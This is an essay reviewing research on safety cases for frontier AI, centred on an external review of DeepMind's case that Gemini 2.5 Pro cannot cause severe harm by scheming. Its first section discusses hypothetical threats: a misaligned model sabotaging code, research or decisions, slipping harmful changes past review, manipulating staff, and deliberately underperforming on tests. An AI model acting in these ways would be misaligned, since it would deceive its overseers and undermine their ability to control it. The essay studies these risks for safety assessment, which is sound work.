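In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming when the company uses it internally. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines it as a regulator's assessors might. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft of the paper at the end, but the reviewers otherwise had only what the company had published.

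The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, meaning a grasp of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Google DeepMind's tests of the model are relevant only to the second. The first is a claim about the world, so even perfect test results would not support it.

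The reviewers challenged the first premise with two accidents. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop a single change that nobody was trying to hide from reaching a critical system, so a misaligned model might not need exceptional stealth to get a harmful change through.

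CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as the threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, and a model trying to cause an outage would still have to find a change that would pass review. That takes some skill, but perhaps not as much as a top human saboteur has. Google DeepMind had supported its premise with a short paragraph saying that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging the company. The reviewers fairly call this an intuitive analogy, and one good counter-example is enough to show that it needs more evidence.

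They had to choose a threshold because the safety case never defines "severe harm". Another Google DeepMind paper describes it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact level to society. The reviewers settled on more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They looked for several other things that an assessor in an older industry would expect:

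| What the reviewers looked for | What the company had published |
|---|---|
| The decision that the case supports | No clear statement of whether it affected the release of Gemini 2.5 or was only research |
| A model of the system | None; "AI model" might or might not include tools, memory and filters |
| A description of the setting | "Internal deployment", which could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
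| A hazard analysis | Three informal threat models (sabotage of code, of research and of decisions), without structured ratings of severity or probability |
| Conditions under which the case expires | A statement that it covers immediate successors within four months, with no measurable sign that it has stopped holding |

The lack of expiry conditions is more serious for AI than it would be for an aircraft. The safety case relies partly on the model being unable to understand its situation, but Google has good commercial reasons to build that ability because it makes an assistant more useful. An aircraft maker doesn't work after certification to develop a fault that its safety case rules out.

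The reviewers also looked for ways harm could occur without a scheming model. In one, staff come to rely on the current model and let their safeguards weaken, and a later model exploits the weakened safeguards. Testing either model alone would not reveal this, because the danger builds up within the company between one model and the next.

On the second premise, the reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini does poorly at the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the underlying abilities in real use. The tasks were narrow, and a deployed model might have tools and memory that the tested one lacked. The reviewers also objected that Google DeepMind had not proved the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. That doubt is legitimate, but probably no developer could prove this today.

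They praised Google DeepMind for publishing the case at all and for being unusually open about its own doubts. They wrote that their criticisms reflect the state of the whole field. They could not tell which teams would use the model, what oversight those teams had, or whether the company had a proper hazard analysis that it had not published.

It is less clear how much the formal method, Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to devise, contributed to the review. Before the structured work began, each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, and many of the later findings were already in those notes. The more experienced reviewers spotted more. One formal step, weighing each piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false, was helpful as an exercise but produced no directly useful results. A company in a hurry might therefore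 get a good part of the benefit from a few days of an experienced assessor's time.

### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, because they had to work everything out to write it. AI can now produce a convincing safety case that nobody has thought through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes checking the decision-maker's understanding directly.

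The decision-maker would have to understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why the choice takes the form it does. For each of these four, they should be able to explain it, reason about it, predict what would change under different conditions, challenge it and revise it, which makes 20 things to test. They also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. A chief executive may not need to know how a particular test works internally if only the result matters, but failing to understand an assumption that the whole argument depends on is a reason to wait.

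Four people tried this over 12 weeks, with help from a team leader and the method's developer. They played the safety experts and the decision-maker at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted to use Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software faster.

The team first tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case and found that it was little help to a customer. RobotCorp's limit for damage was $10 million, one-hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The case also depends on oversight inside Google, which a company doesn't get when it buys access to the model. Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply a safety case for the model as a component and state the conditions under which that case holds, as suppliers of safety-critical parts for railways and cars already do.

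RobotCorp had planned to use Gemini throughout the company. During the exercise, the team narrowed this to a coding agent for product developers, then concluded that even this was premature and recommended only investing in more controls and evidence. When they compared their work with official British guidance on malicious employees, they also noticed they had forgotten that an AI might manipulate staff or help a dishonest employee. Testing Gemini's coding would not have led them to these workplace hazards.

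Saying "not yet" is easier for a company with no customers or deadlines. The draft safety case also had a risk target of 1 in 10,000 that was not derived from anything. The team devised tests of whether the decision-maker understood the case, but nobody took them, so it is unknown whether they could distinguish a manager who understands the case from one who has memorised the summary.

### How much depends on the analysts

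Carlucci and colleagues think other analysts would plausibly draw a different control diagram from the same documents and find different hazards. Rismani and colleagues say that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the result, and suggest that several analysts compare their lists. Neither team measured how much analysts disagree. In Tetteh and colleagues' experiment, one language model listed about four times as many unsafe control actions as another. This gives a rough idea of the possible disagreement, though human experts might agree more closely.

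Such disagreement is tolerable when the aim is to find hazards, because a company can combine two teams' lists into a better one. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to claim that a list is complete.

The three papers from 2026 are also less independent than they look. Two of Carlucci's co-authors helped review Google DeepMind's case, and Barrett and Bloomfield led both that review and the work on understanding. These researchers are all sympathetic to systems safety. Sceptics with the same documents might have found the same gaps but thought fewer of them important.

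### Whether the methods reduce accidents

None of these trials counted accidents, so they don't show whether fixing the gaps, doubts and missing documents they found would make a system safer. Older industries have had decades to test this, but the evidence from them is thin.

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three engineers at the University of York, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The admission is notable because York did much of the research that established the method. The main earlier review drew on published literature and interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. In 2016, Sujan and colleagues, including Habli, had reached much the same conclusion about the evidence.

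The York engineers add that poor evidence for safety cases doesn't mean they fail, and that nobody has established whether most other safety activities work either. Companies seldom share their safety cases, and no senior manager will pay to build the same railway signalling system twice so researchers can compare two methods. The engineers think the useful question is whether spending the same money on something else would prevent more harm.

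People have made claims about safety cases in the offshore oil industry that go beyond what they know. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, writes that major accidents in the North Sea stopped recurring once safety cases were introduced. In a 2011 paper, Leveson claimed almost the reverse, saying that offshore oil was among the industries with "much higher accident rates" after adopting them. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies that she gave no source and that published North Sea data don't support her. Wilkinson had helped to develop the British offshore regime as a regulator, and the data he cites begin only in the late 1990s, after the regime was in force.

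Disasters are too rare to settle this. Suppose that one on the scale of Piper Alpha happened every 20 years on average, and that safety cases made no difference at all. The chance of going 25 years without one would still be:

e^(−25/20) ≈ 0.29

Even a clean record over that time would therefore be weak evidence. Britain also moved its offshore inspectors to a new agency in the same period, so nobody can separate the effects of the two reforms.

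The best study Wilkinson could find, a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, reported "good support" for the view that Britain's offshore rules had improved how companies find and control hazards. For some companies, writing the safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations so systematically. Others doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The AI trials offer the same kind of evidence, that people who use the method notice things they had missed. The comparisons that Leveson and Thomas cite for STPA are similar, since they count the scenarios analysts found rather than the accidents companies avoided.

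Nobody has a dependable way to score a safety case. Rushby (2017) describes how two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, examined 12 proposed methods for calculating how much confidence a safety case deserves. They got implausible results from all 12 by slightly changing the inventors' own examples. Rushby thinks these methods treat a safety case as a collection of evidence and ignore whether the argument makes sense.

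### Nimrod and confirmation bias

Safety cases can also do harm if they persuade people that a dangerous system is safe. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers.

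The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the Haddon-Cave review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave thought the work was doomed by a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An AI company could easily think the same way about a family of models that millions of people have used without a disaster.

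Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists his proposals, which included writing safety cases in-house, making them shorter and renaming them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. In a statement on the *Nimrod Review* that December, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Feakins and colleagues point out that the new name didn't last.

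Leveson drew a harsher conclusion about safety cases. She set out her objections at length in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised them in a 2014 mailing-list message (*NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*). She thought that people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and that reviewers who read their argument tend to fall into the same way of thinking. She also thought that regulators couldn't realistically hire enough experts to judge every argument on its merits. She preferred fixed rules based on past accidents. Greenblatt later had a similar worry about researchers who write safety cases for AI.

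*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) observes that her diagnosis is close to Haddon-Cave's. Other engineers share it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. Others in the same mailing-list discussion disagreed, including Ladkin (2014), who asked why the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. The 737 MAX, which engineers with similar delegated powers helped to certify, has since weakened that example.

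Leveson's alternative is also hard to apply to frontier AI. Aviation has a century of crashes to base rules on, while AI developers have a few recent incidents and models that keep gaining new abilities. Wilkinson would counter the bias with a strong regulator. He thinks Leveson paid too little attention to how British and Australian inspectors challenge what operators submit. Barrett and Bloomfield's team followed another piece of Leveson's advice by trying to show that Google DeepMind's system was unsafe. This made them good critics, but unlike an inspector, they couldn't demand a missing hazard analysis or delay a release until they had read it.
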